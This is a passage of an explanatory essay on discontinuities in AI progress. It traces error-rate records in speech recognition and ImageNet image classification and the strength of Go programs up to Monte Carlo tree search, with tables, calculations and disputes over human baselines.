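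The exact figures are not very reliable, because they extrapolate a line fitted to at most 140 hours of data over several more powers of ten. The line was already flattening in the later data set, where the error rate fell by about 8 points per tenfold increase in data between 1 and 33 hours, but by fewer than 5 between 33 and 123 hours. Still, the slope was a reasonable guide to the next few years. The record error rate on the 2003 telephone test fell by 4.3 points within a year, which matches the drop Moore's line gives for ten times the data, although a new training technique accounted for about 1.4 of those points.

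Grace reports that by 2012 Moore thought progress in transcription was slowing and that error rates in conversational speech seemed to be approaching a floor of 20 to 50%. This was already too pessimistic for telephone calls, where the best systems had gone below 20% in 2004, but it fit meetings better. In NIST's early meeting tests, recognisers did about as well as on telephone calls when each speaker wore a microphone, but made nearly twice as many errors with a single distant microphone.

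### Deep networks replace the Gaussian mixtures

Between 2009 and 2012 several groups replaced the Gaussian mixtures with deep neural networks and left most of the recogniser as it was. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, describe the change. The network takes several neighbouring frames as input and outputs a probability for every state of the hidden Markov model. The search through possible word strings needs the reverse, the probability of the sound given the state. By Bayes' rule, the program can get this, up to a factor that is the same for all states, by dividing the network's output by how common the state is:

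p(x | s) ∝ p(s | x) / p(s)

The old method also supplied the labels for training the neural networks. Nobody had marked by hand which state each 10-millisecond step belonged to, so researchers first trained a Gaussian system and used it to align the recordings with their transcripts. *Neural Networks for Acoustic Modelling part 2*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh, describes a network for one small test that has 183 outputs, one for each of the three states in each of 61 phones.

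That small test was TIMIT, a collection of read sentences on which systems identify phones (individual speech sounds) instead of words. In 2009, Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton reported in *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition* that deep networks beat the established methods on TIMIT. The networks' phone error rate was 23.0%, according to Lee and Lee (2011). A year later, Dahl, Ranzato and colleagues reached 20.5%, lower than any previously published result for speakers the system had not heard.

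Dahl, Yu and colleagues (2011) then tried a deep network on real speech with a large vocabulary, using spoken queries to Bing, Microsoft's search engine. The network got 16.0% fewer queries wrong than the better of two Gaussian systems and 23.2% fewer than the weaker one.

Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, compared a deep network with Gaussian mixtures on part of NIST's 2003 telephone test. The deep network cut the error rate by about a third, from 27.4% to 18.5%. The result came about a year before a deep network broke the record in the ImageNet image-classification contest. According to a follow-up paper, *Feature engineering in context-dependent deep neural networks for conversational speech transcription* (2011), the networks had up to nine hidden layers and more than 9,000 states, and were trained on just over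 300 hours of calls from the Switchboard collection.

The 27.4% baseline was well above the record error rate of 16.1%, which IBM had set on the 2003 test seven years earlier. IBM used Gaussian mixtures, about seven times as much training speech and several rounds of adaptation. The baseline and the new system both went through each recording once and did not adapt to the speaker. IBM's result and the new one do not cover exactly the same calls, but the new method seems to have come close to the record, without beating it, using a far simpler system.

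The improvement was still large for a single change. The best published error rates had fallen by about 6% a year from 2000 to 2004, and at that pace a cut of a third would take six to seven years. At the pace of 2003 to 2004, it would take less than two. Both are below the ten years AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity. By 2013 the reduction on Switchboard had grown to over 40%, and Seide (2013) called it "arguably the largest gain obtained through a single technology" in speech recognition.

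The networks kept improving partly because they made better use of data. In a Gaussian system, each state needs enough examples of its own, and IBM had found no benefit from going beyond about 10,000 states. In a network, all the states share the hidden layers, so examples of one state can help the network recognize others. With 2,000 hours of training speech, Saon and colleagues got their best results with 32,000 states. This is close to what Moore had asked for in 2003, a method that learns more from the same recordings.

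### Who could have seen it coming

Few people expected the change, even within the field. *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023) collects the answers to a questionnaire that Moore had given to speech researchers at a workshop every six years since 1997. The median predicted date for a recogniser as accurate as an average human transcriber moved from 2020 in the 1997 survey to 2030 in 2003 and 2035 in 2009. The goal was therefore 23 years away in the first survey and 26 years away in the 2009 one. In 2009, 29% of respondents also thought that most recognisers would never completely stop using hidden Markov models.

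Outsiders were pessimistic too. *Rest in Peas*, an essay discussed on the technology site Slashdot in May 2010, declared speech recognition dead. Its title was a speech recogniser's mistranscription of "rest in peace".

Neural networks had also disappointed speech researchers in the past. Researchers had combined them with hidden Markov models long before 2009, but most of the field preferred Gaussian mixtures. Athanassios Protopapas, a cognitive scientist, recalls in a comment on Language Log that he was "almost laughed out of the room" in 1996 when he told interviewers at the research company BBN that he wanted to work on neural networks for speech. By 2006 the field was less hostile, and Chen and colleagues mentioned "increasingly successful" methods based on neural networks as an alternative to their own.

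The best early evidence came from the smaller tests. Someone who followed the TIMIT results could have suspected by 2010 that Gaussian mixtures would soon be overtaken, though recognizing phones in carefully read sentences is very different from transcribing telephone conversation. The Bing experiment was stronger evidence because it used spontaneous speech and a large vocabulary. From its results, one could have predicted an improvement of perhaps 16 to 23% on Switchboard, about half to two thirds of what Seide and colleagues found. The record curve was no help because it was flat, which is consistent both with a method that is about to be replaced and with a problem that nobody can solve.

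### From 14% to 5.5%

After deep networks became the standard approach, the record error rate on Switchboard fell quickly. The table lists the main results. Those from 2015 on all come from the Switchboard part of NIST's 2000 test.

| Year | Team | Method for scoring frames | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | IBM | Gaussian mixtures | 43% |
| 2000 | Cambridge University | Gaussian mixtures | 19.3% |
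| 2004 | IBM | Gaussian mixtures | 15.2% (2004 test) |
| By 2015 | Several | Deep networks | 12–14% |
| 2015 | IBM | Deep networks | 8.0% |
| 2016 | IBM | Deep networks | 6.6% |
| 2016 | Microsoft | Deep networks | 5.8% |
| 2017 | IBM | Deep networks | 5.5% |

The teams reached these error rates through many modest improvements. To build its 8.0% system, IBM combined two types of network, which cut the error rate to 9.3%. A larger language model of the old kind brought it to 8.8%, a second type of language model to 8.4% and neural language models to 8.0%. Microsoft and IBM later added networks with a memory for earlier frames and very deep networks borrowed from image recognition.

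The table shows no break in 2011, but it may hide one because the 2004 test was harder than the 2000 one. The record fell by about 6% a year both from 2000 to 2004 and from 2004 to 2015. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), IBM's researchers ran the same networks on both tests, and one that scored 8.0% on the Switchboard part of the 2000 test scored 11.0% on the 2004 test. If that ratio also held for older systems, IBM's 15.2% in 2004 would correspond to about 11% on the 2000 test. IBM's best result before the 8.0% system was 10.4%, so the record would have barely changed for a decade.

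This conversion is crude. The IBM researchers note that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard part of the 2000 test also appear in the training data, and that their networks are very good at memorising speech patterns, so that test may be especially easy for newer systems. Even so, a plateau followed by a steep fall probably describes the decade better than a steady fall of 6% a year.

From 2015 to 2017 the record error rate fell from 8.0% to 5.5%, or about 17% a year, roughly three times the average since 2000. It fell in three steps, none of them dramatic, which removed 18%, 12% and 5% of the remaining errors. The later fall was therefore smooth but much steeper than before, so the regime shift in speech recognition was mainly a change of slope.

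Forecasters who assumed the past rate of improvement would continue were too cautious. In 2015 Saon and colleagues extrapolated from past trends and expected systems to match the human error rate, which they put at about 4%, within the next decade. The error rate had fallen by an average of 8% a year since 1995, and at that pace it would have reached 4% in about eight years. In January 2016 Xuedong Huang, Microsoft's chief speech scientist, expected parity with humans within three years, according to Moore's timeline *Progress & Prospects in Speech Technology*. Microsoft announced parity that October. Huang wrote on Language Log that he had not believed it possible that year.

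### The dispute over human error

Whether Microsoft had matched people depended on how many errors people make. For years, researchers had cited a human error rate of 4% on Switchboard. The figure came from *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (1997), where Lippmann credited it to a personal communication, so nobody could check how it was measured.

Microsoft made its own measurement of human error for *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016). It added the NIST recordings to a commercial transcription company's weekly work without telling the transcribers. One person typed each segment and a second corrected it. They got 5.9% of the words wrong on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, a companion set of calls between friends and relatives. Microsoft's system had error rates of 5.8% and 11.0%.

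IBM's researchers suspected that careful people could do better. They hired three transcribers who knew about the experiment and had studied the transcription rules, and a fourth to check their work. The best of the three had an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. IBM's new system set records on both, at 5.5% and 10.3%, but made more errors than that transcriber.

The Microsoft team (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2017) replied that human accuracy depends on effort. IBM's transcribers had made 12 to 18 listening passes in total and could hear a speaker's whole side of the call, while Microsoft's had worked on separate snippets. Earlier studies of similar calls had found that transcribers disagree on 4.1 to 4.5% of words when extremely careful and on 9.6% when working quickly. The team titled its journal article *Towards Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*,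 which is more modest than the original title.

Both sides were partly right, but the Switchboard differences are tiny. That part of the test has about 21,400 words, so Microsoft's lead of 0.1 percentage points over its transcribers is about 21 words, and IBM's deficit of 0.4 points is about 86. On CallHome, IBM's system made about 750 more word errors than its best transcriber, which is much better evidence that people were still ahead. CallHome also has less in common with the training data, which consisted almost entirely of calls between strangers.

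Many people then took the 5.1 to 5.9% range for a general human error rate (*Human and Automatic Speech Recognition Performance on German Oral History Interviews*, 2022), although it applies only to this set of calls. The Switchboard test was also becoming less useful for measuring progress, because a good part of the last few per cent of errors came from the test itself. In *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) corrected mistakes in the reference transcripts and changed the scoring rules, which lowered the research record to 2.3%.

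### Harder speech

Error rates on more difficult recordings still had plenty of room to improve, and in at least one case they fell smoothly. *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (2023) tested archived versions of Apple's recogniser on recordings of people who stutter. The error rate fell with every later version tested, from 29.5% in autumn 2017 to 19.9% in spring 2022. That is an average fall of a little over 8% a year, close to the average pace on Switchboard from 1995 to 2015.

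Training sets have since grown to roughly the sizes at which Moore, by extrapolation, expected errors on broadcast news to come close to zero. In a comparison reported by UZH News (2025), the University of Zurich's news service, one version of OpenAI's recogniser Whisper did better than human listeners in noise. That version was trained on more than 500 years of speech (about 4.4 million hours), and the default version on over 75 years (about 660,000 hours). The Zurich researchers add that people need only a few years of listening to do as well, and that recognisers still have considerable trouble with almost all languages other than English.

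*Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound* (2025) tested several recognisers on a sample from PennSound, an archive of poetry recordings. The recognisers' error rates were low enough that the researchers planned to transcribe the whole collection automatically and make it searchable. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system* (2026) puts the best current error rates at about 2% for read speech and 5 to 12% for spontaneous speech, compared with 20 to 30% for leading systems in 2005. Slang, emotional speech, background noise, distant microphones and people talking over each other cause many of the remaining mistakes.

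## Image classification before and after 2012

Image classification had the best-known jump of the five fields. In 2012, the third year of the annual ImageNet contest, a neural network from the University of Toronto had a top-5 error of 16.4%, while the best of the other teams had 26.2%. Within two years, almost every team was using similar networks, and by 2017 the winning error had fallen to 2.3%. By AI Impacts' measure, the 2012 result was only about three to six years ahead of trend, but that figure is based on just two earlier contests, so it is weak evidence for or against a jump.

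### Hand-designed features

Before 2012, most image classifiers worked in three stages. They first took many small patches from a photograph and described each one with a list of numbers, using a formula that engineers had designed by hand. The most popular formula, SIFT, records the directions in which brightness changes within a patch, so it picks up edges and corners and is little affected by lighting.

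The second stage combined the patches into one list of fixed length. In the simplest version, called a bag of visual words, researchers sorted similar patches from the training photographs into perhaps a thousand groups. For a new photograph, the program counted how many patches fell into each group. A bicycle might give high counts for thin bars and curved edges. These counts didn't include where things were in the picture, so many systems also counted patches separately in different regions.

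The third stage was usually a linear classifier. For each class, such as "bicycle", it multiplied each number in the list by a weight specific to that class and added up the results to get a score. Only this stage learned from the labels, so more labelled data could not recover a useful detail that the first two stages had discarded.

By 2012, the leading teams were using a richer second stage, the Fisher vector. ImageNet's results page for that year describes the University of Oxford's version, which modelled typical patches with a mixture of 1,024 Gaussians. Speech recognisers used the same kind of mixture for sounds. Oxford's system then recorded how the patches in each photograph differed from the typical ones, using about 135,000 numbers for SIFT and as many again for colour.

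The main test of image classification systems had been the PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) contest, which ran every year until 2012. It had 20 classes of object, and for each class a system had to rank the test photographs by how likely they were to contain an object of that class. The score, average precision, is 100% if every photograph with, say, a car ranks above every photograph without one.

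*The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, by Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, compares the competition's entries from 2009 to 2012 on the same test photographs. The best classification score rose in all 20 classes over those years, though not every year. The 2012 winner beat the previous year's best in every class except potted plants. Its scores ranged from 58% for potted plants to 97% for aeroplanes and averaged 82%. Progress was less steady in detection, where systems also have to locate each object. Grace notes that it was slow in 2011, when some scores fell.

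So the old approach had not clearly stalled on classification. But each winner mostly added something to the same pipeline, such as a finer way of summarising patches or the output of an object detector. Some of the gains may also have come from extra data, because the training and validation set grew from 7,054 photographs in 2009 to 11,540 in 2011.

### A million labelled photographs

Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues first presented ImageNet, a much larger collection of labelled photographs, in 2009. They took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and searched the web for matching pictures in several languages. They paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to confirm what each picture showed. Several people voted on each picture, and they collected more votes for difficult categories such as Burmese cats than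 for easy ones such as cats.

The contest used 1,000 of ImageNet's categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the 2012 edition had 1,281,167 training photographs, over a hundred times as many as PASCAL VOC, plus 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for the final test, whose labels the organisers kept secret. The classes were also much finer. PASCAL VOC had one class for dogs, while ImageNet had 120 breeds from 2012 on.

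A bigger training set helps every method, most of all those with a lot to learn. The old pipeline learned only its final weights from the labels, while a deep network learns its features as well. With only a few thousand photographs, a deep network tends to memorise them instead of finding patterns that apply to new ones.

### How AlexNet works

The Toronto team of Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered the 2012 contest as SuperVision. Their network, later known as AlexNet, takes in the raw colour values of the pixels and learns everything else from the labelled examples.

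AlexNet is a convolutional network, so its early layers slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the pixels under the filter by the weights and adds up the results. For example, a filter with the weights −1 and 1, applied to a row of pixels with brightness 2, 2, 9, 9, gives 0, 7, 0. It responds only at the edge between dark and light. A convolutional network learns useful weights through gradient descent, so nobody has to choose them by hand.

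*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017), a reprint of the 2012 paper with new commentary, describes a network whose first layer has 96 filters. Each filter covers 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, so it has 363 weights, and the whole layer has about 35,000. The filters move four pixels at a time and produce 290,400 outputs. If each output had its own weight for each of the 150,528 input values, the layer would need about 44 billion weights. Using the same filters across the whole image avoids nearly all of these, and it also lets the network find an edge anywhere once it has learned to find it in one corner.

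After training, many of the first-layer filters responded to edges at particular angles or to patches of colour. Four more convolutional layers combine these responses into more complicated patterns. In between, pooling steps keep only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood, so the exact position of a pattern matters less. Three ordinary layers then turn the results into a probability for each of the 1,000 classes. The network has about 60 million weights. Each convolutional layer has at most 1% of the weights, but removing any one of the convolutional layers made the results worse.

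Training such a large network was the hard part. The team wrote fast code for graphics chips, which do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Two chips with 3 gigabytes of memory each took five to six days to go through the training photographs about 90 times. The team also used a function in each unit that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In a test on a smaller network, this made training six times as fast as with a traditional S-shaped function.

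Even with 1.2 million photographs, the network was large enough to memorise much of its training data. The team used two main remedies:

- They trained on random crops and mirror images of each photograph, and slightly varied the colours. The crops and mirror images alone gave 2,048 versions of each photograph, though these were very similar to one another.
- They switched off a random half of the units in two of the last layers at each training step. This technique, called dropout, keeps units from relying too heavily on particular other units.

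Without either one, the network overfitted badly. Other refinements mattered less. Training a network across two chips, rather than one about half the size on a single chip, lowered the top-5 error by 1.2 percentage points. Scaling each unit's output by the activity of its neighbours cut it by another 1.2 points, overlapping the pooling regions by 0.3, and averaging the predictions for ten crops of each test photograph by 1.3. If these gains add up, a network without any of them would have had an error of about 21% on the 2010 test, compared with 17.0% for the full version and 25.7% for the best earlier method. On that assumption, slightly over half of the improvement came from training a deep convolutional network at this scale.

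### Why 2012 has two winning scores

People quote AlexNet's 2012 error rate as both 16.4% and 15.3% because the team submitted two main entries. The first averaged the predictions of five similar networks trained only on the contest's data, which reduced the error rate from 18.2% for a single network to 16.4%. The second added two networks that had first been trained on a much larger release of ImageNet, with 15 million photographs in 22,000 categories, and the seven networks together reached 15.3%.

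The lower figure was the winning score, but 16.4% is better for a record curve because that result, like those of the earlier winners, used only the supplied data. Up to 2014, the table includes only results obtained this way, with figures from Russakovsky and colleagues. The later figures are the contest's winning scores.

| Year | Winner | Method | Top-5 error | Errors removed since previous year |
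|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and University of Illinois | Hand-designed features | 28.2% | – |
| 2011 | Xerox | Hand-designed features | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | Toronto (AlexNet) | Convolutional networks | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Convolutional networks | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | Google (GoogLeNet) | Convolutional networks | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | Microsoft (ResNet) | Convolutional networks | 3.6% | 46% |
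| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | Convolutional networks | 3.0% | 16% |
| 2017 | Momenta and Oxford (SENet) | Convolutional networks | 2.3% | 25% |

### The size of the jump

The winning error fell by 2.4 percentage points from 2010 to 2011 and by 9.4 from 2011 to 2012. At the 2010–2011 rate, the second fall would have taken 9.4 / 2.4 = 3.9 years. It took one year, so AlexNet was 2.9 years ahead of trend.

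AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* doubts that raw error is the right scale, since going from 50% to 49% is surely easier than halving an error of 2%. It therefore also tries the logarithm of the error, on which equal steps remove equal shares of the errors, and the reciprocal, which is roughly the number of photographs per mistake:

- **Raw error:** (25.8 − 16.4) / (28.2 − 25.8) − 1 = 2.9 years
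- **Logarithm:** ln(25.8 / 16.4) / ln(28.2 / 25.8) − 1 = 4.1 years
- **Reciprocal:** (1/16.4 − 1/25.8) / (1/25.8 − 1/28.2) − 1 = 5.7 years

All three are below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. Using 15.3% instead of 16.4% raises them to about 3.4, 4.9 and 7.1 years, still below the threshold.

But on raw error, no result in 2012 could have counted as a ten-year jump, because even a perfect classifier would have been only 9.75 years ahead. On the other two scales, the winner would have needed an error of about 9.7% on one and 13.3% on the other. The finding that AlexNet was not a ten-year jump is therefore less informative than it seems.

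The two earlier contests are also a poor guide to the old rate of progress. Xerox came second in 2010 with an error of 33.6%. If the winning team had not entered that year, the record would have fallen by 7.8 points from 2010 to 2011, and AlexNet would have been only 0.2 years ahead of trend on raw error, which would erase nearly the whole jump. Only four teams took part in 2011. AI Impacts itself calls the shape of the curve before AlexNet "entirely ambiguous".

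The organisers had also changed the classes, replacing 321 of the 1,000 in 2011 and another 90 in 2012, when they added the dog breeds. This may explain why the best conventional entry did slightly worse in 2012 than the winner had in 2011, even though the University of Amsterdam reported that its own system had improved. For the unchanged 2010 test, Krizhevsky and colleagues list errors of 28.2% for the 2010 winner, 25.7% for the best method published after that and 17.0% for a single AlexNet. These results give a jump of about 2.5 years on raw error, so the change of classes did not create the jump.

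### Why researchers were stunned

Computer vision researchers compared AlexNet with its rivals, which was more revealing than a trend drawn from two data points. In 2012, the next three teams had error rates of 26.2%, 27.0% and 27.1%. They used similar methods and finished within a percentage point of each other, while AlexNet was almost ten points ahead of the best of them. The test used 100,000 photographs, too many for chance to explain the gap. In ImageNet's analysis of the contest, AlexNet did better than the runner-up on nearly all of the 1,000 categories. Its biggest lead was 52 percentage points, on weasels, and its biggest deficit was 6 points, on fountains and a few other categories.

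Yann LeCun, who had helped develop convolutional networks, wrote in a 2013 email quoted by Grace that the "entire CV [computer vision] community was stunned". He credited the team's success to eight months of trying out variations and to very fast code for graphics chips, which let them train a model in about a week on one machine. He didn't think the method itself was new.

The result also contradicted a common belief in the field. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that most researchers thought a vision system needed careful design by people who understood the task. Around the time of the contest, a leading conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks and so offered no insight into how to design such a system.

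### Earlier successes of neural networks

The idea behind AlexNet was more than twenty years old. LeCun and his colleagues had published a convolutional network for reading handwritten digits in 1990, and the best-known version, LeNet, dates from 1998. These networks worked well on small, simple images. Photographs vary far more, and researchers long lacked the labelled data and computing power to train networks on them.

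Graphics chips began to change that before 2012. Dan Cireşan and his colleagues at the Swiss research institute IDSIA used them to train convolutional networks. With these networks they won contests in 2011 for recognising handwritten Chinese characters and German traffic signs. On the traffic signs, their system made fewer errors than the average person. By early 2012, their networks had an error rate below 0.3% on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, close to human performance. The Toronto team knew this work and compared the layout of its own network to one of Cireşan's.

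LibreTexts' *Recent progress in image recognition* describes a 2012 paper by researchers at Stanford and Google, who trained a network on 16 million ImageNet photographs in 20,000 categories. The network classified 15.8% of photographs correctly on its first guess. Grace reports that this was a 70% improvement on the previous best, which must have been about 9%. The task was much harder than the contest's, which had 1,000 classes.

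From these successes and the 2011 speech result, an attentive observer could have predicted that a neural network might soon win the ImageNet contest. The margin was harder to predict, because traffic signs and digits are much easier to tell apart than breeds of dog, and nobody had a strong reason to expect the same proportional improvement as in a field as different as speech. A cut of about a third, as in speech, would have taken the 2011 record error rate to around 17%, very close to the actual result.

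Some experts expected little progress. In May 2012, the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote that in vision and language, the best software tended to plateau well below human ability and then improve extremely slowly. Grace quotes a later email in which Davis called Hinton's success a startling improvement, though he still thought diminishing returns were common.

### The steep fall to 2017

AlexNet started a faster trend. The winning error rate fell by 9% from 2010 to 2011, but by an average of about a third a year from 2012 to 2017. The 36% drop in 2012 was larger than the drop in 2013 but smaller than those in 2014 and 2015. On a logarithmic chart, the years from 2011 to 2015 therefore form a fairly straight, very steep line, and AlexNet doesn't stand out. As in speech recognition, the lasting effect was a faster rate of improvement, although in image classification the first step was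 also clearly visible in the results.

Krizhevsky and colleagues predicted in 2012 that their results would improve simply with faster graphics chips and larger datasets. Better designs also helped. Clarifai, which won in 2013, averaged the predictions of several large networks. In 2014 the University of Oxford's team used up to 19 layers with weights, compared with AlexNet's eight, and came second with an error rate of 7.3%. Microsoft's ResNet had 152 layers in 2015. Very deep networks had been hard to train, and ResNet made them easier to train by adding each block's input to its output, so that a block only had to learn a correction to its input.

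More people were also working on the problem. The contest drew 21 teams in its first three years combined, 24 in 2013 and 36 in 2014. Most of the newcomers used convolutional networks, so many teams could look for improvements to the new method at once.

The pace slowed after 2015, when the winning error was already below 4%. The contest ended in 2017.

### One person's 5.1%

News reports about machines overtaking people on ImageNet usually relied on a human error rate of 5.1%, which comes from a single person. Russakovsky and colleagues had two people label test photographs by choosing up to five of the 1,000 categories for each, and showed them 13 example pictures per category. The first person practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500, with an error rate of 5.1%. The second practised on 100 and labelled 258, with an error rate of 12.0%.

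The first person made 76 mistakes on 1,500 photographs, an error of 5.1%. GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, made 102 on the same photographs, an error of 6.8%. In early 2015, a Microsoft team reported a system with an error of 4.94%. This was effectively a tie with the human, because with 1,500 photographs, chance alone makes the 5.1% uncertain by about 1.1 points either way. The 3.6% error of late 2015 was more clearly below this one person's.

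The system might not have beaten a better-prepared person. The two people labelled 204 of the same photographs, and both were wrong on only five. If they had always picked the better of their two answers, their error rate would have been 2.4%. That is optimistic, since they wouldn't know whose answer was better, but it suggests that each person's mistakes were often avoidable.

Many of those mistakes had little to do with eyesight. Nearly half of the second person's errors came from overlooking the correct category in the long list, and more than a third of the first person's came from confusing similar kinds of animal, such as dog breeds. GoogLeNet had more trouble with things that people find easy. About a fifth of its mistakes involved small or thin objects, such as an ant on a flower stem, and 13% involved photographs with colour filters. The first person made no mistakes for either reason.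 The networks' lower total error therefore did not show that they were better at recognising images in general, because part of their advantage came from having learned the list of categories.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) also tested five untrained people, whose error rates ranged from 11% to 26%, with a median of 19%. AlexNet beat that median in 2012 and ResNet beat the trained person in 2015, so AI crossed the range in three years, compared with about 49 in chess. But the chess range runs from beginners to world champions with decades of practice, while the ImageNet range ends at someone who had practised on 500 photographs, which takes about eight hours at a minute each. Nobody knows how well a person could do after years of training, so the three-year figure probably understates how long AI would take to cross a comparable range.

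### Wrong labels and the remaining uses of the test

As errors approached 2%, flaws in the labels began to matter. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test photographs and found that five (0.3%) had a wrong label. Photographs that showed many objects but had only one official label were a bigger problem. They caused 24 of GoogLeNet's 102 mistakes, and those 24 made up 1.6% of the photographs checked.

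In 2021 Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated that about 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set were wrong. Top-5 scoring reduces the effect of some of these errors, because a system can still include the official label among its five guesses. Even so, a system that matches the labels more closely may only have learned the labellers' habits, and a difference of a few tenths of a point between two leading systems is weak evidence that one recognises objects better.

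The average also hides large differences between classes. When Russakovsky and colleagues took the best result for each class from any entry between 2012 and 2014, accuracy was 100% for 121 classes but only 59% for the hardest. Difficult classes included hooks, water bottles and velvet. ImageNet's objects are also fairly large, filling 36% of the picture on average, compared with 24% in PASCAL VOC, so a high score is weak evidence that a system can find small things in a cluttered scene.

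In 2025 and 2026, the ImageNet test is of little use for ranking the best systems. General-purpose models may also have been trained on some of the test photographs, which have been online for years. ImageNet is still useful for controlled comparisons, in which researchers train different networks from scratch on the same photographs. These can show whether a new design learns more from the same data, or how much less computing power it needs to reach a given accuracy. The computing power needed has fallen a great deal since AlexNet.

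## Go from the first programs to AlphaGo

The methods that worked in chess failed in Go. In 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the best Go programs still needed a head start of about eleven stones against teenage trainees. Two changes in method closed the gap. Programmers introduced Monte Carlo tree search in 2006, and it made programs as good as strong amateurs within about six years. Progress then levelled off for several years, until deep neural networks took programs past the best professionals.

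In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Stones don't move once placed, but a player can capture a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

### Many moves and no simple score

A Go player has about 250 legal moves per position, compared with 35 in chess, according to *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo. Even with the best possible pruning, each extra ply multiplies the work by about 16 in Go and 6 in chess. At Deep Thought's speed, a program could search almost seven plies in three minutes in Go and ten in chess.

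That loss is serious, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because chess programs that searched seven plies already had ratings of about 2000. The bigger problem was scoring the positions at the end of the search. In chess, adding up the values of the pieces gives a decent first estimate of who is winning. Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, note that counting stones in Go is a poor guide, and that nobody had found good rules to replace it. A single stone can determine whether a large group survives, and so reverse the result of the game. Many researchers concluded that no program could represent or learn a good evaluation function for Go.

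Without one, faster computers were of limited use. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, a page on Nick Wedd's website computer-go.info, reports that extra processor power made little difference from about 2000 to 2006.

### The Ing challenges

Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that programs were better than human beginners by 1987. The early ratings are mostly informed guesses, though, because programs rarely played in human tournaments.

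The best data from this period comes from the Ing Cup, a computer Go contest that ran until 2000. The winning program played against young trainees of about amateur 6 dan, with larger prizes for winning at smaller handicaps. Grace puts progress in these challenges at a bit under one stone a year, in uneven steps. The record handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, and at another point didn't move for three years. Some of this unevenness comes from the prize rules, since the handicap could only fall by two stones at a time.

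The handicaps probably also made the programs look better than they were. In 1997 the leading program, HandTalk, beat two of three trainees who gave it 11 stones, which puts it at about 6 kyu. A year later Jean-loup Gailly, an amateur 5 kyu, gave a commercial version of HandTalk 20 stones and won, which would put it at about 25 kyu. The website computer-go.info suggests that the commercial version may have been weaker, but that the main reason for the gap was that Gailly had played many games against the program to learn how to exploit its mistakes.

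### How Monte Carlo tree search works

Programs solved the evaluation problem by playing a position out to the end many times, with random or quickly chosen moves for both sides, and counting the wins instead of judging the position directly. One playout is weak evidence, but if Black wins 700 out of 1,000, Black is probably ahead. Rémi Coulom's Crazy Stone was the first program to use this idea successfully, according to the blog post *Notch one more for computers*.

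Monte Carlo tree search uses the results to decide which moves to examine next. The program repeats four steps thousands of times:

1. **Selection:** it follows promising moves from the current position through the tree it has built so far.
2. **Expansion:** when it reaches the edge of the tree, it adds a new position.
3. **Playout:** it plays from there to the end of the game.
4. **Update:** it adds the result to the win and visit counts of every move on the path.

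When time runs out, it usually plays the move it has visited most often.

Selection has to balance good moves against moves that the program has barely tried. A common rule, UCT, picks the move with the highest value of

w/n + c √(ln N / n)

where *n* is the number of times the program has tried the move, *w* is how many of those tries ended in a win, *N* is the total number of visits to the position and *c* is a constant. Suppose the program has visited a position 100 times. Move A has won 36 of 60 playouts, move B 15 of 30 and move C 4 of 10. With *c* set to 1, the three values are 0.88, 0.89 and 1.08, so the program tries C next, even though C has the worst results so far. As the visits to C add up, its bonus shrinks, and the program gives up on it unless the results improve.

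This method also made faster computers useful again, because more playouts make the counts more reliable. Grace found that in the middle of the strength range, a Go program won about 65% of games against a copy with half the computing power, a gain of roughly 100 Elo points per doubling. The gain was smaller at higher strengths.

### From 1 dan to 5 dan

The clearest record of the next few years comes from KGS, an online server where people and programs play rated games. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* reports that Zen19, a version of the program Zen, was ranked 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012, an average gain of 1.3 ranks a year. Grace found a gain of about one rank a year using monthly averages and including other programs.

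Whether progress sped up in 2006 depends on how far one trusts the older data. If HandTalk was 6 kyu in 1997, the record rose by only half a rank a year from then until 2009, and the new method more than doubled the rate. If one uses the Ing challenges of the 1990s instead, the rate hardly changed. The first comparison has the advantage of covering the years when faster computers had stopped helping. But HandTalk's rank is more likely to be too high than too low, and if the program was weaker, progress before 2009 was faster and the acceleration smaller. With either comparison, the acceleration was greater on the Elo scale, because a rank is worth more points among dan players.

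Two matches show how fast the programs were improving. In December 2010 John Tromp, an amateur 2 dan, played Many Faces of Go for a $1,000 bet and won all four games. In January 2012 he played a second match, against the program Zen, and lost by 3 games to 1.

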